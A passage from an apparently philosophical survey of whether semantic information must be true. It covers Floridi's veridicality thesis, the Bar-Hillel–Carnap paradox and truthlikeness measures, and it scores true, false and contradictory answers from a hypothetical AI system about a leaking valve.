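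This problem may not be very serious. "Nobody knows this sentence" causes similar trouble for knowledge, and philosophers haven't concluded that people can know falsehoods. Anyone who uses the word "true" already has to deal with "This sentence is false", and a defender can hope that one solution will cover both. Lundgren replies that the huge literature on truth might justify special restrictions for truth, but no comparable work supports them for information. That is a fair complaint about the state of the theory, but a much weaker objection than a charge of inconsistency.

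### How scientists use the word

The case for non-veridical accounts has support beyond the failure of Floridi's arguments. Christopher Fox made an early version of the case in 1983, based on the verbs "inform" and "misinform". In Lundgren's summary, a person informs someone of something by telling them so while being in a position to know, and misinforms them by informing them of something false. Being in a position to know presumably means having access to the facts, since nobody can know a falsehood. A railway clerk who misreads the timetable would therefore inform a passenger of the wrong platform, and misinforming is one way of informing. Fox expected what holds for the verb "inform" to hold largely for the noun "information" too.

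Floridi doubts that we can move so easily from an act to its content. He also suspects that people who use "informed" this way really mean "told". We hesitate to say that someone was informed of a contradiction, though we can say they were told one. But we hesitate much less over ordinary falsehoods. "The clerk informed us that the train was on time, but it was late" is good English.

Scarantino and Piccinini rely on scientific usage instead. Cognitive scientists say that the mind processes information, whether or not the content is true. One psychologist, for example, reported in 2002 that older adults were more likely than young adults to believe "false information". Computer scientists, as Dretske conceded, use the word in the same way. If the thesis were true, both groups would be wrong about their own subject, because minds and computers would process information some of the time and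 misinformation the rest. Scarantino and Piccinini find this conclusion uncharitable and unnecessary, because these scientists use "information" to mean representation, and a representation can be wrong.

The argument is about more than vocabulary if false content affects people's thinking in the same way as true content. Fresco and Michael, in *Information and Veridicality* (2016), hold that the thesis that information must be true is false if information is supposed to help explain human cognition. As de Medeiros reports their view, people process content in the same way whether or not it is true. Lundgren cites a 2016 experimental study by Thorson, which found that negative political information continued to shape people's attitudes after it had been effectively discredited. An explanation of those attitudes has to mention the false content, and calling that content misinformation, as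 Floridi would, does not improve the explanation.

The link with knowledge, Dretske's main reason for requiring truth, is also open to challenge. Fresco, McGivern and Ghose (2017), in *Information, veridicality, and inferential knowledge*, argue that people can gain knowledge by inference from false information. Suppose a gauge reads 41 when the pressure is 42, and an engineer infers from the reading that the pressure is below the danger level of 100. The engineer seems to know this, even though the premise is false. Floridi could say that the engineer's real information was that the pressure was somewhere near 41, but the engineer may have reasoned only from the exact figure.

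### Whether usage settles anything

Floridi accepts that people constantly talk about false information. He quotes American laws against disparaging food, such as one in Ohio that defines false information as "information not based on reasonable and reliable scientific inquiry, facts, or data". But he denies that such talk shows false information to be a kind of information. There are plenty of false policemen, and they aren't a kind of policeman either. In his view, everyday uses of a technical word can be too loose to guide a theory, or wrong.

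Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson developed a related defence of Floridi's theory in 2007 against Fetzer and another critic, Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic. Fetzer had pointed out that false theories such as phlogiston theory can be scientifically productive, and that blood spots, medical scans and tree rings carry information without being structured like sentences. Floridi cites Dodig-Crnkovic for the view that false statements which might have been true can count as information, because they can be useful in inquiry or tell us what could have been the case. According to de Medeiros, Sequoiah-Grayson replied that both critics had mistaken the scope of Floridi's theory, which has a particular target. The word "information" has so many uses that no theory could fit them all, so finding one that Floridi's theory doesn't fit is no objection to it.

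This works against a critic who only gives examples. Even if phlogiston theory was productive, Floridi can still call it misinformation. Even Scarantino and Piccinini think Fetzer's point about tree rings is poor, because we can easily state in a sentence that a tree has thirty-three rings.

They consider Sequoiah-Grayson's reply as an objection to their own argument and accept that a few stray uses would prove little. But they claim that the non-veridical sense is central to how two sciences describe and explain what they study. If so, Floridi can't just call the usage loose. He would have to show that those sciences would explain more if they changed it. He hasn't tried to, and he might say he doesn't need to because his definition is meant for the theory of knowledge. But then the definition has no bearing on what psychologists ought to call information.

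### Advice and instructions

Much of what people call information is neither true nor false. Scarantino and Piccinini say that when a flight attendant tells passengers to buckle up, the passengers receive information about what to do. The same goes for warnings, invitations and promises. They find a parallel in computers, where data and instructions are both strings of digits, and the same string can be data at one moment and an instruction at another. If data can carry information, it is hard to see why instructions can't. Instructions would then carry information without being true, so there seems to be no reason false data couldn't do the same.

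This last step is the weak one. Floridi sets aside instructions, orders and invitations at the outset, and allows that they may be information in another sense. He can say that truth is the standard for factual content and that instructions have a different standard. Scarantino and Piccinini know this, and offer the argument only as a reason to find false information plausible.

The example is still awkward for anyone who wants to score an AI system's answers by whether they are true. Instead of B, the system could reply "Shut the north, upper, cold valve." That answer is not false, so it isn't misinformation in Floridi's sense, but an engineer who follows it shuts the same wrong valve.

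### A dispute about a word

Floridi and his critics agree about most of the examples. They all accept that B is meaningful but false, and that believing it leads the engineer to the wrong valve. They may therefore disagree only about the word "information". Søe's *A Floridian dilemma. Semantic information and truth* tests this possibility with a method from the philosopher David Chalmers.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. Suppose Sue says something false that she believes. If one person says that Sue lied and another says she didn't, they may agree about everything Sue said and thought, and differ only over whether "lie" covers honest mistakes. To test whether a dispute is verbal, Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and asking the parties to restate their disagreement without it. If they can't find anything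 left to disagree about, the dispute was verbal.

Søe applies this by replacing "information" with each side's definition. Floridi is then claiming that well-formed, meaningful, truthful data must be true to be well-formed, meaningful, truthful data. For his opponents, Søe uses the definition of Don Fallis, a philosopher who works on disinformation and counts any representational content as information. They are then claiming that representational content need not be true to be representational content. Both claims are trivially correct, and neither side would deny the other's.

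Chalmers's variant for questions of the form "What is X?" gives each side its own numbered term. Here, information₁ is truthful semantic content, and information₂ is semantic content in general. Fallis accepts that some content is truthful, so he accepts that information₁ exists. Floridi needs a general notion that covers both information and misinformation, so he accepts information₂. They also agree that information₁ is part of information₂. They disagree only about which of the two should be called "information", and Søe concludes that the dispute is verbal.

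Søe still thinks the choice of definition matters, because it affects how we classify true statements that mislead. Partly for that reason, Søe recommends the non-veridical definition. The choice also reflects what each side wants from a theory. Floridi wants information to replace justification in the analysis of knowledge, whereas Fallis and Fetzer want to define disinformation, and Scarantino and Piccinini want to make sense of cognitive science.

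### More than one concept

If Søe is right, the obvious response is to keep both concepts. Shannon thought no single concept of information was likely to serve every application of his field, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even surveys of the subject don't converge on one definition. Scarantino and Piccinini, who are pluralists of this sort, think we need separate theories for physical signals and for conventional ones such as sentences. They don't object to a truth-requiring concept for special purposes.

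Floridi is partly a pluralist too. In 2003 he wrote that words with as many senses as "information" can be fruitfully defined only for a particular context. Scarantino and Piccinini object to his stronger claim, made in 2007, that his principles belong in *any* satisfactory account of semantic information. Pluralism undermines that claim but doesn't refute his definition.

Several disagreements remain even if we stop using the word "information", and these are the ones worth pursuing. One is whether a person can come to know something by reasoning from a falsehood, as Fresco, McGivern and Ghose believe. If so, a theory of knowledge can't rely on true content alone. Another, which calls for experiments, is how far true and false content have the same effects on people who can't tell which is which. Philosophers could also agree that B has content but disagree about whether its score should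 be equal to A's, lower, or negative.

Which of the two concepts to use depends on the task. A maintenance log meant to contain only established facts should exclude B, so Floridi's definition suits it. Someone investigating why the engineer shut the cold valve has to include B, because it is the answer the engineer read.

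## Why does a contradiction come out as the most informative statement?

In the theory that Carnap and Bar-Hillel published in 1952, B contains exactly as much information as the correct answer A, and the contradiction E, "North, not north, upper", contains more than either.

### What a statement rules out

They started by requiring that if one statement implies another, the information in the first must include the information in the second. For example, "north, upper" implies "north", so anyone who has the information in the longer statement also has the information in the shorter one.

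Several definitions of a statement's content would satisfy this requirement. Carnap and Bar-Hillel chose the set of possible states that the statement rules out, because that made amounts of content easiest to define. (Strictly, the content is the set of negations of those states, but the count is the same.) D rules out the four south valves. A rules out those four and three more, and F rules out none.

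The simpler of their two measures is the share of possible states that a statement rules out, when all states have equal weight:

cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

Here p(s) is the logical probability of the statement s. The other measure is in bits:

inf(s) = log₂ (1 / (1 − cont(s))) = −log₂ p(s)

This has the same form as Shannon's formula for a single message, but uses logical probability instead of how often a source sends that message. The six answers score as follows.

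| | Answer | p | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "North, upper, hot" (true) | 1/8 | 7/8 | 3 |
| B | "North, upper, cold" (false) | 1/8 | 7/8 | 3 |
| C | "South, lower, cold" (false) | 1/8 | 7/8 | 3 |
| D | "On the north side" (true) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| E | "North, not north, upper" (contradiction) | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
| F | "One of the eight" (tautology) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Why there are two measures

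Carnap and Bar-Hillel needed two measures because they found that our intuitions about adding information conflict. Suppose the engineer hears "north", then "upper", then "hot". These facts are independent, so it seems each should add the same amount. Each does add one bit under inf, but under cont they add 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, because each new fact rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

Now suppose the engineer crosses off the valves one at a time. Each message rules out a different valve, so again it seems that each should add the same amount. This time cont gives that result, assigning 1/8 to every valve. With inf, the first valve crossed off is worth about 0.19 bits and the seventh is worth a full bit. That also makes some sense, because eliminating one of the last two valves leaves only one possibility, while eliminating one of eight hardly helps.

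Another oddity of inf is that two statements can carry more information together than the sum of their separate amounts. "On the north side" carries one bit. "Either the north, upper, hot valve or one of the south valves other than the lower, cold one" also leaves four possible valves, so it too carries one bit. But only one valve fits both statements, so together they carry three bits. This never happens with cont. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that "amount of information" covers at least two different ideas, and that no single measure could satisfy every intuition about it.

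### Where the infinite score comes from

No valve fits E, so E has a logical probability of 0 and a cont of 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible value. log₂ 0 has no value, but −log₂ p grows without limit as p approaches 0, so Carnap and Bar-Hillel set the inf of a contradiction to infinity. These results would be the same however we weighted the eight valves, because a contradiction always has a probability of 0.

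After seven messages, only one valve is left on the list, and the engineer has all three bits. An eighth message that rules out that valve too adds another 1/8 on the cont measure, just as the others did, but infinitely many bits on the inf measure. Carnap and Bar-Hillel work through the same process with the 64 possible outcomes of their census. The most specific consistent statement carries six bits, and only messages that contradict themselves or earlier messages carry more.

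So even a true message can get an infinite score. Suppose the engineer has accepted C and the AI system then corrects itself with A. By itself, A carries three bits, but relative to C it carries infinitely many, because no valve fits both answers.

The result follows from the requirement about implication, whichever formula is used. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. From "north and not north" we can infer "north", and therefore "north or hot". But we also have "not north", which leaves "hot". The same steps lead to "cold" or any other statement. The information in E must therefore include the information in every other answer. To avoid this, a theory has to restrict the requirement, exclude contradictions from its scope or use a different logic.

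### "Too informative to be true"

Carnap and Bar-Hillel admitted that the result might seem strange at first, since no ideal receiver would accept a contradiction. They replied that information in their sense does not have to be true. A false sentence that rules out a great deal is highly informative in that sense, whatever its scientific value. They called a contradiction "too informative to be true" because it rules out too much.

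This is reasonable to say about B but less satisfying for E, because the ideal receiver would reject E and so get nothing from it. The theory isn't inconsistent, since that receiver was only an informal illustration, but it is then unclear what E has an infinite amount of.

Floridi, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004), named the result the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox, "with a little hyperbole". He notes that most later writers either ignored it or put up with it. He explains it as a conflict between these claims:

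- The less probable a statement is, the more content it has.
- The more content a statement has, the more informative it is.
- A contradiction is not informative.

Each is plausible, but they can't all be true of a statement with a probability of 0.

False statements score as well as true ones, and contradictions score highest of all. Refusing to score contradictions would solve only the second problem, because B would still get three bits.

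False statements can even score higher than true ones given some evidence. Suppose the plant's records show that each hot valve is three times as likely to leak as each cold one. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's relative measure, which uses a statement's probability given the evidence, then assigns about 2.4 bits to the true answer A and 4 bits to the false answer B.

That is a defect only if the measure is supposed to reward truth. Someone comparing two forecasts before the event may just want to know which is more specific, and can't yet use a measure that depends on the outcome. A contradiction's infinite score seems to have no similar use.

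### Information that informs nobody

Lundgren rejects the claim that more content makes a statement more informative. He distinguishes being information from being informative, so E can be information without being informative, and he thinks this leaves no paradox to solve. He can also say that B is less informative than A.

This deals with both worries, but if informativeness depends on truth, Carnap and Bar-Hillel's cont and inf don't measure it. Lundgren suggests that Floridi's substitute, which scores a message by its distance from the actual situation, might fix the technical problem, but he deliberately doesn't commit to any measure. He therefore keeps a non-veridical definition of information but gives up the non-veridical account of informativeness.

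He is also cautious about how strongly informativeness depends on truth. He says that false information is "generally" less informative than true information, and that how informative Newton's theories are depends on what we use them for. He needs this flexibility because a rule that gave every falsehood zero informativeness would make the caterer's false figure of 201 guests less informative than the true range of 100 to 200.

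In *Information and Veridicality*, Fresco and Michael also deny that information and informativeness are the same. They add that the result would seem paradoxical to someone who thinks that logic is a theory of inference, or that a valid argument is enough to make an inference rational, but they reject both ideas.

Every step in the argument from "north and not north" to "hot" is valid. But an engineer who received E and believed everything it implies would conclude that every valve leaks and that none does. A sensible engineer would ask the system again. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, whose work Fresco and Michael cite, distinguished what a set of beliefs implies from what a person should infer from it. If your beliefs imply something absurd, that is usually a reason to give one of them up. So E can imply every statement without giving anyone a reason to believe any of them.

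This explains, without changing a formula, why E has the most content and yet is useless. It doesn't explain why B is worse than A, because an engineer who trusts the system can rationally infer from B that the leak is on the cold line. To explain the difference, Fresco and Michael would have to rely on the distinction between information and informativeness, as Lundgren does.

### Leaving contradictions out

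Another way to keep the theory non-veridical is to exclude contradictions before scoring any statements. As Floridi points out, Richard Jeffrey's decision theory leaves out impossible outcomes, and communication theory divides all the probability among the possible alternatives in advance. A contradiction is therefore never one of the options.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel do something similar when they calculate how much information a scientist should expect from an experiment. They list the possible results, exactly one of which must occur, and weight the information in each by its probability. For eight equally likely valves, the expected amount is 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits. A result with probability 0 adds nothing to this average, even though its inf is infinite.

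But the AI system can still print E, even though E doesn't describe any possible leak in the plant. If it does so one time in six, someone designing a communication line for its answers has to allow for E like any other message. So communication theory gives us a reason to leave E off the list of possible leaks, but not off the list of possible answers. Someone scoring the answers would need to check each one for consistency first and report a contradiction as a fault, without giving it a number of bits.

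That check has to cover everything the system has told the engineer, because statements that are consistent individually can contradict each other. Each of the eight messages rules out one valve and carries only 0.19 bits by itself, but together they rule out every valve. Floridi made the same point with his self-contradicting database. Database designers already insist on consistency across all entries, though enforcing it in a large collection can take a lot of work.

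Some writers on information systems have instead given contradictions a score of zero. Adding words to an answer can then reduce its information. "North, upper" carries two bits, but "north, upper, not north" would carry none. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's requirement about implication would then hold only between consistent statements. That seems a minor loss, since consistent pairs like "north, upper" and "north" made the requirement plausible in the first place.

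Excluding contradictions or assigning them zero bits solves the problem of E, but B and C keep their three bits. A non-veridical theorist can accept that if the goal is to measure specificity, but not if it is to measure how much an answer helps the engineer.

### What cont would then measure

Floridi considers a simpler way to dismiss the paradox. Perhaps cont measures how informative a message is before anyone knows the actual state of the world, while his own measure is for someone who does know it. A contradiction could then score high on cont and low on his measure, because the two measure different quantities.

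Floridi accepts that the quantities are different, but thinks this only makes cont more puzzling, because it is then unclear what cont measures if not how informative a message is. Carnap and Bar-Hillel presented it, without qualification, as the amount of semantic information in a sentence. Floridi says there is no uncontroversial sense in which a contradiction or a lie contains more information than a truth.

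He reinterprets cont as the quantity of *data* in a message and limits where it applies. Someone must first list the possible states and a set of messages that covers them without overlap. Every message must also have a probability above 0 and below 1, so E and F get no score.

The limit is sensible, but it is another way of excluding contradictions in advance. An opponent of the veridicality thesis can adopt it too. B also still gets the same score as A under this limit.

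The new interpretation is less convincing. Floridi describes the data as completely uninterpreted, but we can't work out the cont of "on the north side" unless we know what the words mean and which valves they apply to. A better interpretation is that cont measures how specific a message is. This answers Floridi's question and gives an ordinary sense in which the false answer B is richer than the true answer D.

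### Does each side have to accept a paradox?

According to Lundgren, the philosopher Thomas Macaulay Ferguson argued in 2015 that choosing between veridical and non-veridical accounts of information is a dilemma. Non-veridical accounts, which allow false information, face the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. Veridical accounts, which require information to be true, avoid that paradox but face a problem with the sentence "This is not semantic information".

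The self-referring sentence is the more serious problem, because it could make a veridical account inconsistent. Giving E an infinite score is odd, but the theory that does so is consistent. If these were the only options, Ferguson's dilemma would favour the non-veridical side.

Requiring truth may not be enough to exclude contradictions either. Allo (2010), in *A classical prejudice?*, points out that the veridicality thesis is compatible with dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. Dialetheists often cite "This sentence is false" as both true and false. If they are right, some contradictions meet the truth requirement, and a veridical account can exclude them only by adding that information can't also be false. This makes no practical difference to a report about valves, since hardly anyone thinks a leak could be both on the north side and not on it.

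Lundgren thinks his distinction between information and informativeness removes the dilemma, because a non-veridical account no longer has to call contradictions informative. But he also wants to keep "veridical semantic information" as a subtype, and the sentence "This is not veridical semantic information" causes the same problem for the subtype as the original sentence did for Floridi's definition. Lundgren recognises a version of this problem, but it is less damaging for him because it affects only the subtype, and his general definition of information doesn't mention truth.

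A non-veridical account that excludes contradictions from the start avoids both of Ferguson's paradoxes. It never gives E a score, and it lacks the truth condition that the self-referential paradox depends on. But it can't give B a lower score than A, because neither cont nor inf depends on which valve is actually leaking.

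## Can a measure based on truth remove the paradox?

Floridi wanted a measure that depends on which valve is actually leaking. In the 2004 paper that named the paradox, he starts from the idea that a message can miss the exact truth by being false or by being vague. Suppose there are nine people in a library. "There are ten people in the library" and "There are fifty people in the library" are both false, but ten is much closer to the truth. "There is someone in the library" and "There are nine or ten people in the library" are both true, but "someone" leaves open far more possibilities.

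### From discrepancy to informativeness

Floridi calls the distance between a message and the actual situation its discrepancy, written ϑ (theta). It runs from −1 to +1, and any way of measuring it has to meet five conditions:

- The exact truth has a discrepancy of 0.
- A tautology has +1.
- A contradiction has −1.
- A message that is false but could have been true falls strictly between −1 and 0.
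- A message that is true but imprecise, and could have been false, falls strictly between 0 and +1.

Exact truths, tautologies and contradictions therefore get fixed values. For a message that is false but could have been true, the discrepancy is its inaccuracy:

ϑ = −e/l

Here l is the number of components in the message and e is the number that are wrong. B has three components and one is wrong, so its discrepancy is −1/3. This formula would be no use for true messages, because D has no wrong components and would score the same as A. For those Floridi uses vacuity:

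ϑ = n/s^l

Here n is the number of possible states that fit the message, and s^l is the total number of possible states, which is 2³ = 8 for the valves. Four of these fit D, so its discrepancy is 1/2.

The degree of informativeness is then

ι = 1 − ϑ²

which gives A a score of 1, B 8/9, D 3/4 and F 0. A gets its perfect score by stipulation, as Cevolani (2011), in *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information*, points out. One valve in eight fits A, so the vacuity formula would give it a discrepancy of 1/8 and an informativeness of about 0.98.

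Floridi squares the discrepancy partly so that informativeness changes at a simple rate, −2ϑ. He also wanted the first step away from the truth to reduce informativeness more than later steps, much as a first betrayal hurts trust more than a second. But under ι, later errors matter more. In an answer with three components, the first error lowers informativeness by 1/9, the second by 3/9 and the third by 5/9. *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* (Coghill, 2025) drops the requirement that the first step matter most, partly because it arguably conflicts with the simple rate of change.

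Floridi distinguishes the degree of informativeness from the *amount* of information, which he gets from the area under the curve of ι. Between ϑ = 0 and ϑ = 1 that area is 2/3, and he treats it as the maximum amount. A vague message loses the part of the area between 0 and its own discrepancy. As a share of the maximum, the amount left is

1 − (3ϑ − ϑ³)/2

This is 0.3125 for D. "North, upper", which fits two valves, keeps about 0.63, and A keeps everything. This measure falls fastest near the truth, as Floridi wanted, but he defines it only for true messages.

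### A falsehood that outscores a truth

The false answer B has a higher degree of informativeness than the true answer D, yet only D counts as information on Floridi's account. B has no amount of information because the integral covers only discrepancies from 0 to 1. If we measured the area in the same way for negative discrepancies, B's amount would be about 0.52 of the maximum, compared with 0.3125 for D. Floridi left the amount of misinformation for later work.

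He expected such results, and says that a falsehood with a very low discrepancy may be preferable in practice to a truth with a very high one. He adds that someone who prefers such a falsehood needn't accept everything that follows from it. The engineer could rely on B without accepting that the leak is on the cold line, but only if something other than B showed which part to doubt.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy welcomes Floridi's separation of informativeness from information, because it lets the caterer's false figure of 201 guests be more informative than the true range of 100 to 200. This result is sensible, but the inaccuracy formula doesn't produce it. The figure of 201 is a single, wrong claim, so e/l is 1 and the informativeness is 0. A forecast of 5,000 guests would score the same. To get the right result, we would have to measure the error in number of guests instead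 of counting wrong components. Floridi allows this, since he says discrepancies may have to be graded by convention for each application. But then the example supports his general idea of discrepancy and not his formula.

The valves have no such scale, and the formula gives odd results for them. "North, cold" has one wrong component out of two, so its discrepancy is −1/2 and its informativeness is 3/4. D also scores 3/4, so adding a false claim to "north" does not lower the score. D'Alfonso (2011), in *On Quantifying Semantic Information*, finds a similar tie between a true statement and a false one in a case with four facts, and attributes it to using unrelated formulas for truths and falsehoods. Inaccuracy counts components of the message, while vacuity counts states of the world, so there is no reason for 1/2 on one scale to match 1/2 on the other.

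De Medeiros objects to how the theory treats these scores. The formula gives most false statements a positive informativeness, but under the veridicality thesis none of them counts as information. Nothing in the formula restricts information to true statements, so the thesis overrides the mathematical result.

A much simpler measure is enough if the only aim is to keep the thesis and avoid the paradox. Cevolani describes one that gives every false statement zero and every true statement its cont, the share of possible states it rules out. A then scores 7/8, D scores 1/2 and the other four answers score zero. Cevolani rejects this measure because he finds it at least as counterintuitive to call every falsehood uninformative as to call a contradiction maximally informative. His objection is a good reason to want something like Floridi's degrees of inaccuracy, but also a reason to doubt that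 truth should be the dividing line.

### Does the contradiction really score zero?

Coghill accepts the veridicality thesis and Floridi's five conditions for the sake of argument. He argues that the inaccuracy formula breaks two of the conditions.

C gets all three components wrong, so its discrepancy is −3/3 = −1. But C could have been true, and the conditions reserve −1 for contradictions. E, "North, not north, upper", is a contradiction and should get −1, but only one of its three components, "not north", is wrong. The formula therefore gives it a discrepancy of −1/3 and an informativeness of 8/9, the same as B. Any contradiction that asserts and denies the same thing must get one of the two right, so the formula can never give it −1. Coghill concludes that Floridi's theory doesn't solve the paradox it was designed to solve.

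He is right about C. The formula and the condition contradict each other, and D'Alfonso had already remarked in a note that the condition should allow −1. With that change C and E both score 0, but completely false answers then get the same score whatever their length. "South", "south, lower" and "south, lower, cold" all score 0, although Cevolani thinks each is intuitively further from the truth than the one before. Dividing by l + 1 instead of l would keep C above −1 and separate the three answers, but "on the south side" would then score 3/4, as much as the true "on the north side".

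The objection about E is weaker. Floridi offers the formula only for messages that could have been true, and a separate condition assigns contradictions a discrepancy of −1, so his theory can consistently give E zero informativeness. But this zero is a stipulation, like the zero that some writers on information systems assign to inconsistent data, and the measure of discrepancy doesn't explain why E is uninformative. Floridi's remark that a contradiction describes no possible situation does explain it, and a non-veridical theorist can agree with that remark.

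The inaccuracy formula also covers few false statements. It applies only to a list of separate claims, and "the leak is in some valve other than the north, upper, hot one" isn't a list. With eight valves, there are 127 false propositions that could have been true, and only 19 of them can be written as a list of claims about side, level and line.

### Coghill's replacement

Coghill proposes a measure that covers every statement. It places messages on a plane with one axis for vagueness and another for falsity, and the exact truth is where the axes meet. The number of wrong components affects a message's direction from the exact truth, but its score depends only on its distance. To find this distance, r, we count the possible states that fit the message if it is true, or those that don't fit it if it is false. We then subtract one and divide by the largest possible result, which is 7 for the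 valves. The informativeness is 1 − r².

A fits one valve, so its distance is 0 and it scores 1. E fits none of the eight, so its distance is 1 and it scores 0. F fits all eight and also scores 0. D scores 40/49, or about 0.82. The measure needs no special rule for contradictions, which is an improvement.

The problem is how the measure scores false answers. B and C each fail to fit seven valves, so both score 13/49, or about 0.27, although B has one error and C has three. The measure also always gives a statement and its negation the same score. The exact truth scores a perfect 1, so its negation, "Some valve other than the north, upper, hot one", does too, even though an engineer who believes it will check every valve except the one that leaks.

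Coghill defends this result with a familiar puzzle. One of two doors hides a million dollars and the other hides death. There are two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If you know which guard is the liar, you can ask him which door hides the money and take the other door. If you don't, you can ask either guard which door the other guard would recommend, and take the opposite one. He argues that the lie therefore informs you as well as the truth would.

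That is correct, but in both versions you know that the answer you hear points to the wrong door. Similarly, an engineer who knew that "some valve other than the north, upper, hot one" was false could work out exactly where the leak is. An engineer who knew that B was false would have ruled out only one valve in eight, which fits B's low score. Coghill's measure makes sense as a measure of what someone can learn from a message and its truth value together. But most people who ask a question don't know whether the answer they get is true, and if they did, they would have little need for it.

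### Closeness to the whole truth

Philosophers of science had worked on a similar problem for decades before Floridi. Karl Popper wanted to say that science makes progress even when it replaces one false theory with another, so in 1963 he tried to define truthlikeness, or verisimilitude. He proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it implies more truths and fewer falsehoods. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another theory on this definition. In the valve example, B implies the truth "north" but also the falsehood "north and cold", and C implies neither. Because B's extra truths come with extra falsehoods, B can't count as closer to the truth than C.

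Later measures start from the distance between possible states, the share of components on which they differ. The north, upper, cold valve is 1/3 away from the leaking one, and the south, lower, cold valve is 1 away. A statement's score depends on how far all the valves that fit it are from the leaking valve. Frické (1997), in *Information using likeness measures*, proposed using such measures for information itself. They don't rely on probabilities, and they allow false theories to contain information.

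The easiest measure to calculate, from Tichý and the philosopher Graham Oddie, is 1 minus the average distance between the leaking valve and the valves that fit the answer. The valves that fit D are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 away from the leaking valve, an average of 1/3, so D scores 0.67. B fits only one valve, which is 1/3 away, so it also scores 0.67. C scores 0 and F scores 0.5.

D'Alfonso prefers a variant that gives more credit for including the truth. It lists the closeness of each fitting valve from worst to best, repeats the best score until there are eight entries, and averages them. For D the list is 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1, followed by four more 1s, which averages 0.83. Cevolani favours a measure of "partial truth", which subtracts the greatest distance from 1. The worst valve that fits D is 2/3 away, so D scores only 0.33. Cevolani's *Strongly Semantic Information as Information About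 the Truth* (2014) again concludes that partial truth is the best way to develop Floridi's idea.

| | Answer | Floridi's ι | Coghill's measure | Average closeness | D'Alfonso's variant | Partial truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "North, upper, hot" (true) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | "North, upper, cold" (false) | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | "South, lower, cold" (false) | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
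| D | "On the north side" (true) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| E | "North, not north, upper" (contradiction) | 0 (stipulated) | 0 | undefined | undefined | 0 (stipulated) |
| F | "One of the eight" (tautology) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All of these measures rank the exact truth first, but they differ on whether a near miss is better than a vague truth. Partial truth ranks B above D, D'Alfonso's variant ranks D above B, and the average ranks them equally. Which is better depends on what the engineer will do with the answer, so mathematics can't settle it.

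D'Alfonso interprets the average measure as an expected payoff. Suppose the engineer picks at random one of the valves that fit the answer, and earns a payoff equal to its closeness to the leaking valve. This explains why the tautology, F, gets 0.5, which looks wrong for a measure of information. Someone who hears F and picks at random will on average get half the components right. D'Alfonso suggests setting the tautology's score to 0, and he allows other payoffs for other purposes. If only the leaking valve earns a payoff, A gets 1, D gets 1/4, F gets 1/8, and B and C get 0, which makes B worse than no answer at all.

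The components can also have different weights. With weights of 1/6 for the side, 1/3 for the level and 1/2 for the line, B drops from 0.67 to 0.5.

Strangely, the average can give a more specific truth a lower score than a vaguer one. For example, "either north and lower, or hot" implies "north or hot", and both are true, but the more specific statement scores 0.60 and the vaguer one 0.61. Three yes-or-no facts allow 2,187 pairs of true statements in which one implies the other, and D'Alfonso found this reversal in 366 of them. His own variant avoids these reversals.

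A more general problem is that closeness depends on how we describe the valves. Suppose the plant's drawings list three different facts about each valve:

- **Side:** north or south.
- **Loop:** loop 1 contains the north-upper and south-lower valves, and loop 2 contains the rest.
- **Tag:** north-hot and south-cold valves have red tags, and the rest have blue ones.

These facts also identify every valve. The leaking valve is now "north, loop 1, red", and the valve C names is "south, loop 1, red". C now has one error instead of three, so its score on the average measure rises from 0 to 0.67, although it still names the same valve. Floridi's inaccuracy formula has the same problem. A defender could reply that the engineer's question determines which facts matter. That is reasonable if the engineer cares about side, level and line, but the score then measures closeness to the truth for a particular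 purpose. The older measures cont and inf count only possible states, so a new description doesn't affect them.

### What to do with a contradiction

No valve fits E, so the average would require dividing by zero. Niiniluoto's and similar measures don't apply to E either. The usual response is to stipulate a score of 0, but D'Alfonso thinks this discards too much. Suppose a database contains a hundred true entries and someone adds the negation of one of them. The database is now inconsistent, but it still holds a lot of information, certainly more than one containing only "north" and "not north".

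To give contradictions different scores, D'Alfonso borrows a logic in which a component can be true, false or both, and counts "both" as half an error. E then scores about 0.58, a little above the tautology. This fits how a sensible engineer would use E, ignoring the conflicting claims about the side and keeping "upper". The paradox doesn't return, because a contradiction can never score 1. But the method has to distinguish contradictions by their content, while classical logic treats them all as equivalent. If the engineer wants to know how much of the text is worth saving, this method is better than giving every contradiction a score of zero.

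### Between the two camps

Under truthlikeness measures, a score depends on the actual situation, as Floridi thinks it should, and contradictions don't get the highest score. A false answer can still have a positive score and can even score higher than a true one, as his opponents hold. On the average measure, the false B also scores higher than its true negation, "some valve other than the north, upper, cold one", which gets 0.48.

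People on either side of the dispute can therefore use these measures. Frické allows that false statements convey information. D'Alfonso accepts the veridicality thesis and classes B as misinformation, but follows Floridi in saying that misinformation can have true parts. He also suggests a way to measure misinformation, which Floridi left for later work. A true answer scores 0 and a false answer scores 1 minus its information score, so on the average measure B scores 0.33 and C scores 1. Cevolani leaves the thesis open, but recommends treating truth and information as independent concepts and defining truthlikeness in terms of both. Lundgren could also adopt one of these measures, since he defines information without requiring it to be true but thinks that informativeness depends on truth.

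Calculating any of these measures requires knowing the actual situation. Floridi assumes complete knowledge of it, which is reasonable for someone marking answers afterwards but doesn't help an engineer who has to choose between them. D'Alfonso suggests that people without this knowledge estimate a score by averaging over the situations their evidence leaves open. The estimate can be misleading even when the evidence is good. Suppose the engineer has found only that the south, upper, hot valve is sound, and considers the other seven equally likely to leak. The estimated score is 0.48 for A, which is exactly true, and 0.52 for C, which is wrong on every point.

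## How do probability-based accounts measure misinformation?

Probability-based accounts measure how an answer changes the probability of each possible state, whereas truthlikeness measures compare the answer's content with the facts. On probability-based accounts, the same words can carry a lot of information when they come from one AI system and none when they come from another.

### Information about a visitor who isn't there

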